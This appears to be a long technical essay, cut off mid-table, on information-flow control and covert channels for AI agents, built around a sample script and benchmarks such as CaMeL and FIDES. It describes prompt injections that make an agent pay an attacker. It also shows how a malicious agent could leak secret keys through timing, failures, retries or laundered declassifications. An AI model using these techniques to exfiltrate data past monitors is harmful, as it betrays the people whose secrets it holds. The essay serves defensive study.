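Without attacks, Randori completed about twice as many tasks as CaMeL with its policies on. The comparison is uneven because Randori enforces only some of CaMeL's policies and its rules are less strict. Randori's programs can also endorse untrusted data, which means deliberately treating it as trusted. Without endorsement, the number of tasks completed with MiMo-v2.5 fell from 31 to 26. The uncertainty is large because there are only 16 different tasks. For GPT-5.2, the 95% confidence intervals overlap, at about 56% to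 94% for Randori and about 11% to 64% for CaMeL with policies.

Most of the attacks don't test the labels. In 97 of the 144 combinations, the attack needs a tool call that the agent's program would never contain, such as a payment when the user asked only for a summary of recent transactions. An agent that writes its program before reading the attacker's text resists these attacks without any tracking. Even with its policies off, CaMeL resisted nearly all the attacks.

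In both of Randori's failures, the user asked the agent to pay a bill described in a file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents with his own payment request. The agent endorsed the details and paid him. No label could show that the bill was false, but a ban on endorsement would have blocked the payment.

These results mainly measure resistance to injected instructions. Some of the tools also check secrecy, for example by requiring that the recipient of a payment be entitled to read its amount and subject. But the tests don't include a program like Fenton's or compare runs that differ only in a secret. With its policies on, CaMeL resisted every attack in the table even though its tracking has the untaken-branch gap. A perfect score on this benchmark therefore can't establish that an agent keeps secrets. The evidence for LLMbda's secrecy comes from the theorem.

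### What the Lean proof assumes

Garby and colleagues wrote the interpreter in Lean, the same language as the proof, and proved that it behaves as the theorem requires, so the guarantee covers the code that runs as well as the design. The proof does not cover the small piece of code that contacts the model over the network.

The interpreter treats any value without a label as public and trusted. If a developer forgets to label the customer file, the interpreter will treat its contents as public and trusted in every later step. The developer also has to put a label check in every tool that sends data out. Garby and colleagues acknowledge that their language assumes all data sources are inside the program. In the banking tests, the account and the files are records in the program's memory, and a payment adds an entry to a list. A real bank or dashboard could change between steps or pass the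 data to someone else, and the theorem doesn't cover either case.

The proof that the interpreter matches the theory also assumes that the model's reply depends only on the current conversation and chance. A hosted model that remembered earlier conversations would break this assumption. If an agent showed such a model customer rows in a side conversation, the model could repeat them later in a conversation that LLMbda treats as public.

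Even a model with no memory receives whatever the program sends it. LLMbda lets a program send secret data to the model and raises the conversation's label when it does. The theorem doesn't count a company that hosts the model as an observer. Costa and colleagues similarly assume for FIDES that attackers can't directly see what passes between the agent and the model. The policy for report.py bars customer records from the agent's context, so the inspector has to treat `send` as a sink and add a label check before it.

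## Which covert channels remain after the tracked flows are clean?

Even when no labelled value reaches a forbidden sink, someone watching report.py can see how long it runs, whether it fails and how large its requests are. Each of these is a covert channel if it depends on the key or the customer records.

### The confinement problem

The term "covert channel" comes from *A Note on the Confinement Problem* by Lampson (1973). He imagines a customer who runs someone else's program on confidential data. The confinement problem is to stop the program from passing that data to anyone except the customer. A customer who gets wrong answers has them as evidence, but a leak usually leaves no sign. A company that runs an agent's script is in much the same position.

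Lampson sorts the possible channels into three kinds:

| Channel | Lampson's example | Counterpart for report.py |
|---|---|---|
| Storage, which one program writes and another reads | A temporary file that an outsider opens before the program deletes it | The saved file `last_request.json` |
| Legitimate, which the program is supposed to use | The bill for running the program | The request to the dashboard |
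| Covert, which nobody intended for communication | The load on the computer | The time the script takes |

A program that called no other program could not leak, but Lampson considers a ban on such calls quite impractical. It would even forbid opening a file through the operating system, because another program may be able to detect that the file is in use. He therefore lets a confined program call others if they are also confined or if the customer trusts them. The trusted programs, including the operating system, then have to block every channel. Lampson doubts there is any rigorous way to find all the channels in even a moderately complex system.

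Chong, of Harvard University, defines a side channel in his lecture slides as a covert channel that an adversary exploits only by watching. *Predictive Mitigation of Timing Channels for Interactive Systems*, by Zhang, Askarov and Myers, says that an adversary who can also influence the timing can send information through it. A careless agent may leave a side channel in report.py, and a malicious one can arrange the delays to carry as much information as possible.

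### What an observer can still see

Reading the source code reveals some of these channels, but others depend on the machine or the network:

| What the observer sees | Example | What the source code shows |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a run finishes | A bad `days_late` field stops the script | Most causes of failure, but not when the machine will run out of memory |
| Number, order and destination of messages | One geocoder request per late payer | Loops and branches that depend on secrets |
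| Size of messages | A count of 10 takes one more character than a count of 9 | The data, but not the effect of compression or encryption |
| Running time | A longer customer file takes longer to read | Loops that depend on secrets, but not delays from the processor's cache |
| Memory, processor load and power | The same file uses more memory | A rough idea at most |
| Traffic to a language model | Secrets in the context change the length of a reply | Only calls that the program itself makes |

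Most taint tools ignore the number and destination of messages. The typing rules for noninterference cover both when the program determines them, because the rules forbid a request inside a branch on a secret. But when a model chooses the next website after reading private data, that choice doesn't appear as a branch in any program, so the rules can't catch it. *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (2026) calls such leaks behavioral covert channels and notes that an agent can reveal private context this way without transmitting any sensitive data or departing from its task. It cites one attack that infers private information from the sequence of sites an agent visits. A system that labels the whole conversation could block the visit, but it would also block many harmless ones.

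Encryption usually hides what a message contains but not how long it is. The same paper cites studies that found private information leaking from model services through the length and timing of replies and the size of network packets. Generated code can contribute to such leaks when it calls a model or when its output enters an agent's context. If line 12 has printed three customer records into that context, the records may affect the length of the model's next reply, which an eavesdropper can measure without decrypting anything. The inspector can remove line 12, but only the model provider or the network operator can disguise the traffic.

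### More than one bit from termination

If a program gives all its output at the end, a termination-insensitive guarantee allows it to leak at most one bit per run. In *Termination-Insensitive Noninterference Leaks More Than Just a Bit*, Askarov, Hunt and colleagues (2008) showed that the leak can be much larger if the program produces output as it runs. In their example, a program counts upwards, prints each number and hangs when it reaches the secret, so the last number printed is the secret. Checkers of the kind used in Jif, FlowCaml and the SPARK Examiner accept this program, because every number it prints is public and the branch on the secret neither prints nor assigns anything.

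A careless agent could create a similar leak by adding progress messages:

```python
for i, r in enumerate(rows):
    print("checking row", i)
    overdue += int(r["days_late"]) > 30
```

Suppose the number of customers is public and the script hides the text of its error messages. If row 412 contains "n/a", the conversion fails and the last message is "checking row 412", so the agent learns which customer has the bad field. With 1,000 customers, the script can fail at any of 1,000 rows or finish, which gives 1,001 possible results, or about 10 bits. An inspector should look for output inside a loop that secret data can stop early.

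Askarov and colleagues also proved an upper limit for programs without randomness. Under their definition, the secret can affect whether the next output appears but not what it is. An observer who waits for up to t outputs can therefore see only t + 1 different things, since the program either stops before one of those outputs or produces them all. This gives

```
information from t outputs                      ≤ log₂(t + 1) bits
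outputs needed to identify every N-bit secret   ≥ 2^N − 1
```

If the secret is a random 128-bit key, a billion outputs raise the chance of guessing it to only about 3 × 10⁻³⁰. The limit gives much less protection to data with few possible values. If `days_late` is always between 0 and 999, then 999 outputs can be enough to identify it.

On a 3 GHz computer, a program that stored each number in shared memory to avoid the delay of printing leaked a 32-bit secret in under six seconds. At that rate, leaking a credit card number with 50 unknown bits would take an estimated 18 and a half days, and a 128-bit key would take more than 10²² years.

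Stricter guarantees also cover termination, but they are harder to satisfy because someone has to prove that the program always finishes, or the rules have to ban every loop whose length depends on a secret. If the number of customers is secret, that ban would reject line 5 of report.py.

### Retry loops

Running a program repeatedly can leak a secret much faster than one long run. In *Multi-run security*, Birgisson and Sabelfeld consider an attacker who can rerun a program with different public input. Even if each run reveals only whether the program finished, the attacker can learn a different bit each time, and so learn an N-bit secret in N runs. Using a program that Jif had accepted, they extracted about one bit per second on a desktop computer, which is fast enough to leak a credit card number in less than a minute.

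Running the same program again on the same data reveals nothing new if the result depends only on that data. A script that repeats a failed post after a network fault therefore poses little extra risk. An agent's retry loop is more dangerous because the agent rewrites the program after each failure, and every new version can test something different about the secret. CaMeL's loop censors the error messages shown to the model, but Garby and colleagues note that this has no formal guarantee. Even without a message, the failure itself is still visible to the model.

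If each attempt reveals one bit, a 128-bit key takes 128 attempts. A cap of five attempts limits the leak to five bits, which still leaves 2¹²³ possible keys. But the cap has to apply to the secret, not just to each job. If report.py runs every night with the same key and each night's attempts reveal new bits, the total grows:

| Attempts allowed per night | Nights to reveal 128 bits |
|---|---|
| 1 | 128 |
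| 5 | 26 |
| 20 | 7 |

Changing the key every week would limit the leak to 35 bits per key at five attempts a night. A company can't replace its customers' records in the same way. Someone may also want only a single bit, such as whether a particular customer is overdue, and no cap above zero prevents that leak.

A loop that ends at the first permitted attempt reveals less, because only the number of blocked attempts can vary. With a cap of five attempts, there are six possible results, or about 2.6 bits. The inspector can use this lower figure only if the agent can't restart the loop.

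Birgisson and Sabelfeld propose a type system that limits the leak from whether a program finishes to one bit over all runs. It prevents data that is both secret and under the attacker's control from deciding whether the program finishes. The system would be difficult to apply to a retry loop. If the model has read an outsider's text, the outsider may have influenced the whole program, so no secret could safely affect whether it finishes. Practising on mock data, as Randori does, avoids the problem.

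### The capacity of a timing channel

Suppose a program can finish after any of m delays that an observer can tell apart, and it runs r times an hour. The channel can then carry at most

```
r × log₂ m bits per hour
```

A program that chooses among four delays can leak two bits per run. At 60 runs an hour, that is 120 bits per hour, so leaking 128 bits takes 64 minutes. At one run a night, it takes 64 nights. These figures assume that someone designed the program to leak. If a script merely slows down as the customer file grows, its delay reveals much the same fact each night.

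The number of delays an observer can tell apart depends on how precisely the observer can measure time. If the running time varies by up to 10 seconds and the observer can measure it to the nearest second, the observer can tell apart 11 delays, which convey about 3.5 bits per run. With a clock 100 times as precise, the observer can tell apart 1,001 delays, or about 10 bits. Making that clock 100 times coarser therefore reduces the leak per run by about two-thirds, while allowing one-hundredth as many runs reduces the total leak by 99%.

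Noise from other programs also slows the leak. With two delays that the observer confuses with probability e, the capacity per run is

```
1 + e log₂ e + (1 − e) log₂(1 − e) bits
```

Lampson warned that noise doesn't close a channel, because a sender can use error-correcting codes to get information through as long as the program has some effect on what the observer measures. If the observer is wrong 11% of the time, each run carries half a bit, so 128 bits take at least 256 runs. If the observer is wrong 40% of the time, they take at least about 4,400 runs.

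*Operationalizing CaMeL* cites Paul Kocher's finding that timing differences of less than a millisecond can leak RSA encryption keys, and later work that recovered other keys from delays in the processor's cache. An inspector can look for some warning signs in the source code, such as a server that checks a password with `==`. That comparison may stop at the first wrong character, so it takes longer when more of the guess is right. Python's `hmac.compare_digest` avoids this. Detecting cache leaks requires tests on the actual hardware, and a clean result shows only that one method of measurement found nothing.

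### Defences and their costs

Lampson's general solution is to let the customer decide what a program puts into each legitimate or covert channel, and to make the operating system enforce that decision. The system might slow the program down or create extra disk traffic to hide the real pattern. He expected this to be expensive and suggested a cheaper alternative for customers who can accept some leakage, which is to limit the channel's capacity. Most of the available defences follow one of these approaches:

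| Defence | What it limits | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed response times | Running time | Every run takes as long as the slowest |
| Batching | Timing and number of messages | Results arrive late |
| Predictive mitigation | Running time, up to a chosen amount of leakage | Some delay and some leakage |
| Uniform errors | What a failure reveals | Faults are harder to diagnose |
| Isolation | Shared files, memory and processor load | A separate machine and fewer tools |
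| Limits on runs | Any leak that needs repeated runs | Some legitimate retries fail |

*Operationalizing CaMeL* recommends several defenses against these channels for agents. An operation returns a result with a place for the answer and a place for the error, instead of raising an error, and the program takes the same steps in the same time whichever place is filled. Tool calls happen in a fixed order and on a fixed schedule. The paper also recommends running each loop a fixed number of times. To hide the number of customers, report.py could always process 10,000 rows and fill the unused ones with blanks. A company with 1,000 customers would then do ten times the necessary work, and the script would still need a rule for files with more than 10,000 rows.

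Predictive mitigation avoids some of this waste. In *Predictive black-box mitigation of timing channels*, Askarov, Zhang and Myers (2010) place a mitigator around a program to delay its outputs. This limits how much information the timing can carry, and the operator can tighten the limit by accepting slower performance. The mitigator treats the program as a black box, so it can work with code that nobody has analyzed.

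Here is a simple version for a nightly script that usually takes under 4 seconds but can take up to 64. The mitigator releases the result after exactly 4 seconds. If the result isn't ready, the mitigator waits until 8 seconds, then 16, 32 and 64, and it never returns to a shorter delay on later nights. The delay can therefore double at most four times, and all an observer learns is on which nights it does. Over a year, the number of possible patterns is

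```
(369 × 368 × 367 × 366) / (4 × 3 × 2 × 1) ≈ 760 million
```

With the mitigator, a malicious script could reveal about 29.5 bits over the year. Without it, a script that could finish after any whole number of seconds from 1 to 64 would reveal 6 bits a night, or 2,190 bits a year. Making every run last 64 seconds would reveal nothing through timing, but it would slow down the shorter runs. The mitigator is a good compromise for a nightly script and a random key, but it is less useful if one slow night could reveal something important about a customer.

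### Applying the defences to report.py

Even if the agent deletes line 12 and removes the request from the log message on line 11, the script can still reveal information to the agent by failing, writing "post failed" or taking longer than usual. It may also never finish, because the `requests` library sets no time limit by default, so line 9 could wait forever for a reply.

A small supervising program can hide all of this from the agent:

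```python
start = time.monotonic()
try:
    subprocess.run(["python", "report.py"], timeout=300,
                   stdout=private, stderr=private)
except subprocess.TimeoutExpired:
    pass
time.sleep(max(0, start + 310 - time.monotonic()))
print("finished")
```

Here `private` is a file that only people entitled to the key and the records can read. The supervisor stops the script if it is still running after 300 seconds, then waits until 310 seconds have passed. In normal operation, the agent receives "finished" after the same delay whether the script succeeded, failed or hung. The supervisor must be outside the agent's control, since an agent that could edit it could remove the delay.

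The drawback is that the agent can't repair a fault it can't see, so either a person has to read the private file or the agent has to reproduce the problem with invented customer data. Odersky and colleagues accept a similar drawback in TACIT.

The supervisor doesn't change what the network can observe. The script still posts as soon as it has counted the customers, so the time of the request gives a rough idea of the size of the file. Holding the result and posting it at a fixed time would hide this. To keep the request the same length, the script could write the count with a fixed number of digits:

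```python
"json": {"overdue": f"{overdue:06d}"}
```

Every count below a million, including 9 and 10, then takes up six digits, but the dashboard has to accept text instead of a number.

If the agent can run other programs on the same machine while report.py is running, it could still learn something by seeing how much memory the script uses or noticing that its own programs have slowed down. Changing report.py can't rule this out, because the effect depends on the operating system and hardware. Running the script on a separate machine removes the most direct ways to observe it, and the extra cost should be small for a job that takes five minutes a night.

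## When may data derived from a secret be treated as public?

The count in report.py comes from customer records, so it carries their label, C, and strict noninterference forbids the script to post it. The company wants it on the dashboard anyway. It therefore needs a declassification, which could look like this in an invented notation:

```python
"json": {"overdue": declassify(overdue, to=DASHBOARD)}
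```

`declassify` returns its argument unchanged and alters only the label. It would do the same for `rows`, so a call to it shows that someone meant to release data, but not that the release is safe.

### Four questions about a release

Sabelfeld and Sands, in *Declassification*, sort the many proposed rules for releasing secrets by the questions they answer:

| Question | Answer for the count | What can go wrong without an answer |
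|---|---|---|
| What is released? | The number of customers more than 30 days late | The same statement releases whole records |
| Who controls the release? | The company | An outsider chooses which customers to count |
| Where does it happen? | In the request to the dashboard | The count also goes to the log |
| When may it happen? | Once a night | Someone compares many slightly different counts |

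A rule that limits how much of a secret may be released at a time can still let all of it leak. In an example from Sabelfeld and Sands, a policy lets a shop log up to four digits of a credit card number with each purchase but doesn't restrict who picks the digits. An attacker who can choose different digits each time obtains a 16-digit number in four purchases.

The release of a secret can depend on an event rather than a time of day. For example, a shop might release a software key only after the buyer has paid. Under some other definitions, a secret may leak if extracting it would take an attacker an impractical amount of computing.

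### Delimited release

Sabelfeld and Myers addressed the first question in *A Model for Delimited Information Release*. The policy lists the expressions whose values a program may reveal. Write E for that list and e(s) for the value of expression e on the original input s. A program P satisfies delimited release if, for all inputs s and t,

```
pub(s) = pub(t)  and  e(s) = e(t) for every e in E
      implies   obs(P, s) = obs(P, t)
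```

If E is empty, this is ordinary noninterference. For the dashboard, E contains the count.

Using the original input prevents laundering, which means misusing a permitted release to get something else out. Suppose a planted request leads the agent to add this line before line 5:

```python
rows = [r for r in rows if r["name"] == "Ana Ruiz"]
```

Line 5 and the `declassify` statement are the same as before, but the script now sends the dashboard 1 if Ana Ruiz is overdue and 0 if she isn't. Comparing a file in which she is the only late payer with one in which Ben Cole is exposes the violation. The permitted count is 1 for both files, but the script sends 1 for the first and 0 for the second.

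The condition doesn't restrict where the release happens. Sabelfeld and Sands give a program that passes even though its `declassify` statement is in a branch that never runs and an ordinary assignment releases the same value. Similarly, if an inspector used one list for every sink, report.py could write the count to its log. Each observer therefore needs a separate list, and the lists for the log and the agent's context are empty. Askarov and Sabelfeld's *Localized Delimited Release* combines conditions on what a program releases and where, because restricting only one leaves room for laundering.

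### Robust declassification

An agent might write a version that counts the late payers in one town:

```python
town = open("town.txt").read().strip()
overdue = sum(int(r["days_late"]) > 30 for r in rows if r["town"] == town)
```

This version satisfies delimited release if the policy permits releasing the count for whichever town is named in `town.txt`. But an outsider who can edit the file can choose a town with only one customer.

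Myers, Sabelfeld and Zdancewic, in *Enforcing Robust Declassification and Qualified Robustness*, require that attackers cannot affect what a program releases or whether it releases anything. An attacker who interferes with the program can then learn no more than one who only watches, so an inspector only needs to check what the program releases when nobody is attacking it.

The rule covers code as well as data. If the agent had read text from customers before it wrote report.py, an outsider might have influenced the `declassify` statement. The company could put the release in a small function that the agent can call but not edit. That function should read the customer file and compute the count itself, because if it accepted a number from the agent, it would release whatever number the agent supplied.

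Full robustness is too strict for some programs, such as a login page, where the person typing a guess decides which fact about the password the page reveals. Myers and colleagues therefore let a program endorse untrusted data, here the guess, and prove a weaker property called qualified robustness. Qualified robustness allows an attacker's influence through endorsed data, so a reviewer has to examine each endorsement.

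Microsoft's *Information-flow control* describes a prototype that applies robust declassification to agents. Before an agent posts to a group chat, the prototype's sample policy checks whether untrusted data could have influenced the call. If not, the message goes out. Otherwise, the policy compares the chat's members with the people entitled to read the content, and if any member isn't entitled, it asks the user and names who would newly see the data. This guards against prompt injection, but because the policy doesn't compare readers in a trusted context, an agent that picks the wrong chat by mistake can still release the message.

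### How much the count reveals

A release can also be measured in bits. Smith, in *On the Foundations of Quantitative Information Flow* (2009), starts from the chance that an observer guesses the whole secret in one try. Let X be the secret and Y the program's output. The chance before and after seeing the output, and the leakage, are

```
V(X)     = max over x of P(X = x)
V(X | Y) = Σ over y of (max over x of P(X = x and Y = y))
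leakage  = log₂( V(X | Y) / V(X) )
```

This is called min-entropy leakage. Suppose the company has 1,023 customers, each of whom is overdue with probability ½, independently of the others. The secret is the list of who is overdue. There are 2¹⁰²³ equally likely lists, so V(X) is 2⁻¹⁰²³. The count can be anything from 0 to 1,023, which makes 1,024 possible outputs. For each of them, the observer's best guess is any list with that many late payers, and the joint probability of that list and that count is again 2⁻¹⁰²³. Therefore

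```
V(X | Y) = 1,024 × 2⁻¹⁰²³ = 2⁻¹⁰¹³
leakage  = log₂(2⁻¹⁰¹³ / 2⁻¹⁰²³) = 10 bits
```

Smith does the same calculation for an election in which only the tally is public. Real customers aren't overdue half the time, but 10 bits is still the limit for one run, because the leakage is never more than log₂ of the number of possible outputs (Boreale, 2014, *On formally bounding information leakage in deterministic programs*).

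A leak of ten bits out of 1,023 is small, but that figure is an average, and some counts can reveal much more. A count of 0 reveals every customer's status. If a company has only one customer, the count leaks one bit, which is the whole secret.

Earlier work mostly used Shannon entropy, which measures average uncertainty. Smith shows that it can rank programs badly. Take a random 128-bit key and two scripts:

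| Script | Shannon leakage | Min-entropy leakage | Chance of guessing the key afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prints the whole key if its last three bits are 0, otherwise prints 1 | About 16.2 bits | About 125 bits | About 1 in 8 |
| Always prints the last 17 bits | 17 bits | 17 bits | 1 in 2¹¹¹ |

By Shannon's measure the second script is slightly worse, though the first gives away the entire key one time in eight.

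By either measure, the amount one release leaks doesn't determine how much repeated releases leak together. If the key is equally likely to be any value, the answer to "is the key equal to g?" leaks one bit by Smith's measure, and so does the answer to "is the key at most g?" But n questions of the first kind can separate the possible keys into at most n + 1 groups, while n well-chosen questions of the second kind can separate them into 2ⁿ, so 128 comparisons are enough to find a 128-bit key.

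### Two counts that differ by one person

Suppose the dashboard also shows the count for every town except Ana Ruiz's, and she is the only customer there. One subtraction gives her status:

```
count(everyone) − count(everyone except Ana Ruiz) = 1 if she is overdue, otherwise 0
```

If the counts are 102 and 101, she is overdue. The smaller group has 1,022 people, so its count has 1,023 possible values. The larger count has two possible values for each of these, which makes 2,046 possible pairs, or just under 11 bits. The second count adds only about one bit to the total, but that bit reveals whether she is overdue.

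A minimum group size wouldn't prevent this, because both groups have more than 1,000 people. The two counts don't have to appear on the same day either. If a customer closes her account and the next night's count is one lower, she was overdue, provided nobody else's status has changed. The company could limit the dashboard to one fixed group and publish less often. Adding a small random number to each count would obscure the difference, but someone who could request the same count many times could average out the noise.

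### Redaction, hashing, aggregation and format checks

Programmers often treat secret data as safe once they have transformed it in one of these ways. For each, the inspector should work out what someone could still learn about the secret from the result.

Redaction removes part of a value, but the remaining part can still identify someone. Suppose a log shows only the last four digits of the telephone numbers of 1,023 customers. There are 10,000 possible endings, so if they are spread evenly, about 90% of the customers have an ending that no other customer shares. Anyone with a list of the customers' full numbers could identify most of the people in the log. If another system hides the last four digits and shows the rest, the two together reveal the complete number.

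Leaving data out can disclose information. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker who gives an agent a mixture of real and invented records and asks it to clean up the list. The records the agent refuses to delete are the real ones. On an agent with live Gmail and Notion connections, this attack had a leak rate of 34.7% against a defence that asks the model to look for privacy violations.

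The hash of a telephone number is easy to reverse by trying every number. A long random key is safer to hash, but adding its hash to the list for delimited release can let the program release the key itself. Delimited release then compares only runs whose keys have the same hash. If no two possible keys share a hash, those runs have the same key, so any output is permitted, including `print(key)`. Sabelfeld and Sands point out that delimited release ignores how hard a hash is to invert. An inspector who permits a hash should therefore also check that the program releases nothing else derived from the key.

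Mixing a secret value into the hash stops outsiders from checking guessed telephone numbers against it. But if each customer gets the same tag every night, someone reading the log can still follow a customer over time.

An aggregate may contain one person's exact data. `max(int(r["days_late"]) for r in rows)` summarizes the whole file, but the result is a single customer's figure. The same is true of an average over a group of one.

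Format checks restrict what a value looks like and not where it came from. A check that the output is a whole number would accept this:

```python
overdue = int.from_bytes(key.encode(), "big")
```

The result is an integer that contains the entire key. Requiring a number from 0 to 1,023 limits each request to 10 bits, but a malicious script could still leak a 128-bit key in 13 nights by sending 10 bits each night. The check is worth having because it limits the rate of a leak, but the inspector still needs evidence that the number is the count.

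### When data passes through a language model

FIDES gives a model's reply the joined labels of everything the model read, so each new document can only shrink the set of people who may see the reply. In Microsoft's example, Alex's agent reads an email from Priya about sales figures and another from Marco. Only Alex and Priya may read the first email, and only Alex and Marco may read the second, so only Alex may read any reply. The agent can't answer Marco on its own, even if the answer contains nothing from Priya's email.

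There are several ways to keep labels from spreading, and they preserve different guarantees:

| Remedy | What still holds | What can escape |
|---|---|---|
| Separate contexts | Whatever the surrounding system guarantees | Nothing extra, but some tasks become impossible |
| Outputs limited to n values | At most log₂ n bits per answer | Any facts that fit, and more with each answer |
| A new reply from the messages that seem to matter | The new reply uses only those messages | Information in the choice of messages |
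| A second model that inspects each output | The inspection always takes place | Anything the second model fails to recognize |

With separate contexts, such as the hidden variables and isolated model in FIDES, the main model never reads the secret. However, Costa and colleagues explain that a planner that passes variables along without reading them can finish a task only if the same tool calls would work whatever the data contains. It can forward the three latest emails to a colleague, but it can't carry out the tasks on a to-do list, because it would have to read them first.

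The small-domain rule in FIDES relaxes the labels when an answer can take only a few values. Each label also records the data's type, and types are ordered by how much information they can carry, from a yes or no, to a choice from a fixed list, to free text. The isolated model's software forces the answer into the type that the main model requested. A policy may then accept a yes-or-no answer where it would refuse text, because a yes or no carries at most one bit.

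This rule is more useful against injection than against disclosure. An attacker who can only switch an answer between yes and no can't insert instructions, but a yes-or-no answer can still reveal a secret, such as whether Ana Ruiz is overdue. Garby and colleagues object that nobody can tell from a given run whether a value admitted under the rule is a harmless release or a real leak. They add that the rule was switched off in FIDES's own tests.

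Costa and colleagues also mention work by Siddiqui and others, who estimate which messages influenced a reply and then generate a new reply from those messages alone. If the system only changed the label on the original reply, any mistake in the estimate could expose a secret. The new reply can't quote the messages that were left out, but the selection was based on the full context. If a secret determined which public messages seemed relevant, the new reply may still reveal something about it, so the method doesn't guarantee noninterference.

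FlowSeal, a defence built by Shim and colleagues, checks every attempt to write or share data. The check runs outside the agent's conversation, so an attacker can't persuade the agent to skip it. An isolated model compares the proposed output with the protected records. Across their tests, FlowSeal leaked between 0 and 3.3% of protected items, while the agent completed 72.4% of harmless tasks, compared with 75.9% for the best of the other defences. The low leak rates are encouraging, but they don't guarantee that secrets stay protected, because a model still judges whether an output reveals anything.

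### Endorsing data without releasing secrets

An agent sometimes has to trust a value that came from an outsider. In an example from Garby and colleagues, an isolated model sorts an email into one of a few categories, and the agent uses the category as the subject of its reply. The email tool accepts only trusted subjects, so the agent has to endorse the category first.

If that email is also confidential, the endorsement must not make its category public. LLMbda keeps trust and secrecy in separate parts of each label, and `endorse` can change only the first:

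```
before endorsement    (untrusted, secret)
after endorsement     (trusted,   secret)
```

The insulated theorem shows that this separation works for every program in the language. The termination-insensitive property that Garby and colleagues proved for LLMbda still holds for an observer who may see data of any trust level, but only up to a certain level of secrecy. It holds whatever untrusted inputs an attacker chooses and whatever the program endorses. A bad endorsement therefore can't turn a secret into public data, though it can make an agent pay the wrong bill.

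If the developer put secrecy in the part of the label that `endorse` may change, the theorem would still be true but would no longer protect secrets. The theorem also doesn't cover deliberate declassification, such as the release of the count. A program with both operations could endorse a town name from an outsider and then declassify the count for that town. To rule that out, the reviewer has to examine the two operations together.

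### What to demand at each release point

For every declassification, a reviewer should ask for a written entry that someone can check against the code. The entry for report.py might look like this:

| Demand | Entry for the count |
|---|---|
| The exact value, computed from the original data | Number of rows in `customers.csv` with `days_late` above 30, with no other filter |
| The destination | The address in `settings.DASHBOARD`, which the agent can't change |
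| Everything that can influence the release | The script, the settings and the customer file, with a note of who can edit each |
| The limit on one release | A whole number from 0 to the number of customers |
| Other releases from the same data | None on the same night; a person reviews any new grouping |
| The person who accepted the remaining risk | A named employee responsible for the customer data |

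The reviewer should also ask for evidence that the code matches the entry. A quick test runs the script with the same key on two customer files and sends the requests to a test server. The files should have the same number of late payers but different names, telephone numbers and overdue customers. Any difference in the requests' contents means that the script releases something besides the count. The test covers only those two files, so for valuable data the reviewer should ask for a proof of delimited release, for example by self-composition.

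## How do AI reviewers, analysis tools and people divide the inspection?

An analysis tool applies the same rules to all the code it covers. AI reviewers can suggest what a piece of data means or what a library function does, and people decide the policy and accept releases. The main risk in combining them is that an AI reviewer's guess replaces something a tool has established or a person should decide.

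In an example from Santra and colleagues, one of an agent's tools stores an access token in shared memory and sends it to a news service. A second tool sends everything in that memory to a service that stores the user's preferences. Static analysis can trace the token to both services, but it can't determine that only the news service needs the token, which it uses to recognize the agent. Santra and colleagues' system, ACaM, uses a language model to make that judgment. The same question applies to the key in report.py, but it is already settled in the written policy, so a model's judgment isn't needed.

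ACaM first uses static analysis to answer every question it can, then has the model answer the rest. The model can't change the answers already settled. It can raise the initial confidentiality label on a channel, such as a file or a shared variable, but can't lower it. A wrong answer from the model can still cause a missed leak, for example if it decides that the preferences service needs the token.

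Santra and colleagues compared ACaM's answers about 24 agents with answers worked out by hand. They used the F1 score, which combines the share of reports that are correct with the share of true cases found, and is 1 for a perfect result. ACaM scored 0.983, static analysis alone 0.934 and language models alone 0.814. The language models' score is generous because it uses the best of twelve arrangements for each agent. When asked to reconstruct a planted leak, the models usually named the secret and the place where it left, but failed to give the complete path between them 40% of the time, compared with 7% for ACaM.

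### Checking a summary that a model wrote

A model's suggestion is most useful when a tool can check it. Kishor and colleagues at Amazon Web Services use a tool to check a model's summaries of Go functions. Their main example, the function `ProcessReq`, uses a parser to extract the body of a web request. It returns an error if the body is empty, and otherwise logs the body and the request's host.

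The model's summary allows only a flow from the request to the logger. Since the function could also change the request or return an error, the checker has to rule out three other flows:

| Flow | Result of the first checks |
|---|---|
| Request to error | Ruled out, because the error is always empty or a fixed message |
| Logger to error | Ruled out for the same reason |
| Logger to request | Not ruled out, because a rough analysis of memory suggests that the parser might change the request |

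For the last flow, the checker examines only the body of `ProcessReq`, not the functions it calls. It then uses a solver to find the most permissive summaries of those functions that would still keep the logger's data out of the request. A more permissive summary leaves fewer flows to rule out.

The parser needs no restriction. It never receives the logger, so the only possible flow is from the request into the parser's result, and its summary can allow that. The checker therefore doesn't have to analyze the parser, which is the most complicated code in the example. The logging function receives the logger, the body and the request, so there are six possible flows, and the solver allows three. One of the other three would change the body, but Go passes a string as a copy, so the caller's string stays the same. The other two would change the request, but the logging function never writes to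 it, so the proof is complete.

The 97 summaries in the study covered 2,535 methods, because a summary of an interface (a set of methods that several types can implement) must hold for every implementation. The checker proved the summaries sound for 93% of the methods. For another 2%, it ruled out every forbidden flow but found features, such as reflection, that its proof doesn't cover. It could not complete the proof for the remaining 118 methods, or 5%.

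The 93% is less impressive than it sounds because, for more than 2,000 methods, the model proposed a summary in which every input may flow to every output, which left nothing to prove. Fewer than 535 methods had a flow to rule out, and the checker failed on 118 of them, or at least 22%. However, the failures appear to come from one interface with many implementations, so nearly all of the 97 summaries may have passed. The summaries that allowed every flow caused no extra false alarms in the tests.

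A proof can fail even when the summary is correct. The checker reports the flow it couldn't rule out, and a person can look for that flow in the code. A team that lacks the time could assume that every input reaches every output, which is safe but may cause false alarms.

Using this method for report.py would take more work. Kishor and colleagues assumed that their existing summaries of Go's standard library were sound, but most of the calls in report.py are to Python's built-in functions and standard library. Python also doesn't require programmers to declare types, so a checker would start with less information.

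### Tracing influence through an agent's records

Ordinary taint analysis loses track of data when a language model rewrites it. *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes NeuroTaint, which looks for such flows in the record of an agent's finished run. The record includes the tool calls, their results and the model's intermediate reasoning. NeuroTaint links each piece of outside text to later steps, even if the agent saved the text to memory and read it again days later.

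For each sensitive action, such as sending an email, NeuroTaint applies a series of tests and stops at the first match:

1. Does the output contain a unique marker that NeuroTaint added to the source text?
2. Do the two texts share enough wording in the same order?
3. Do they have similar meanings, according to a model that turns each text into a list of numbers?
4. Is any short section of the source similar in meaning to the output?
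5. If the source had contained something neutral, would the agent still have taken the action?

A language model answers the last question and states how confident it is.

Cai and colleagues tested NeuroTaint on TaintBench, their own set of 400 scenarios across 20 agent frameworks. Half the scenarios were designed to contain a flow from an untrusted source to a sensitive action. They ran each one five times and took the majority result. They also tested FIDES, the Microsoft system that labels an agent's messages:

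| System | Flows found, of 200 | False alarms, of 200 |
|---|---|---|
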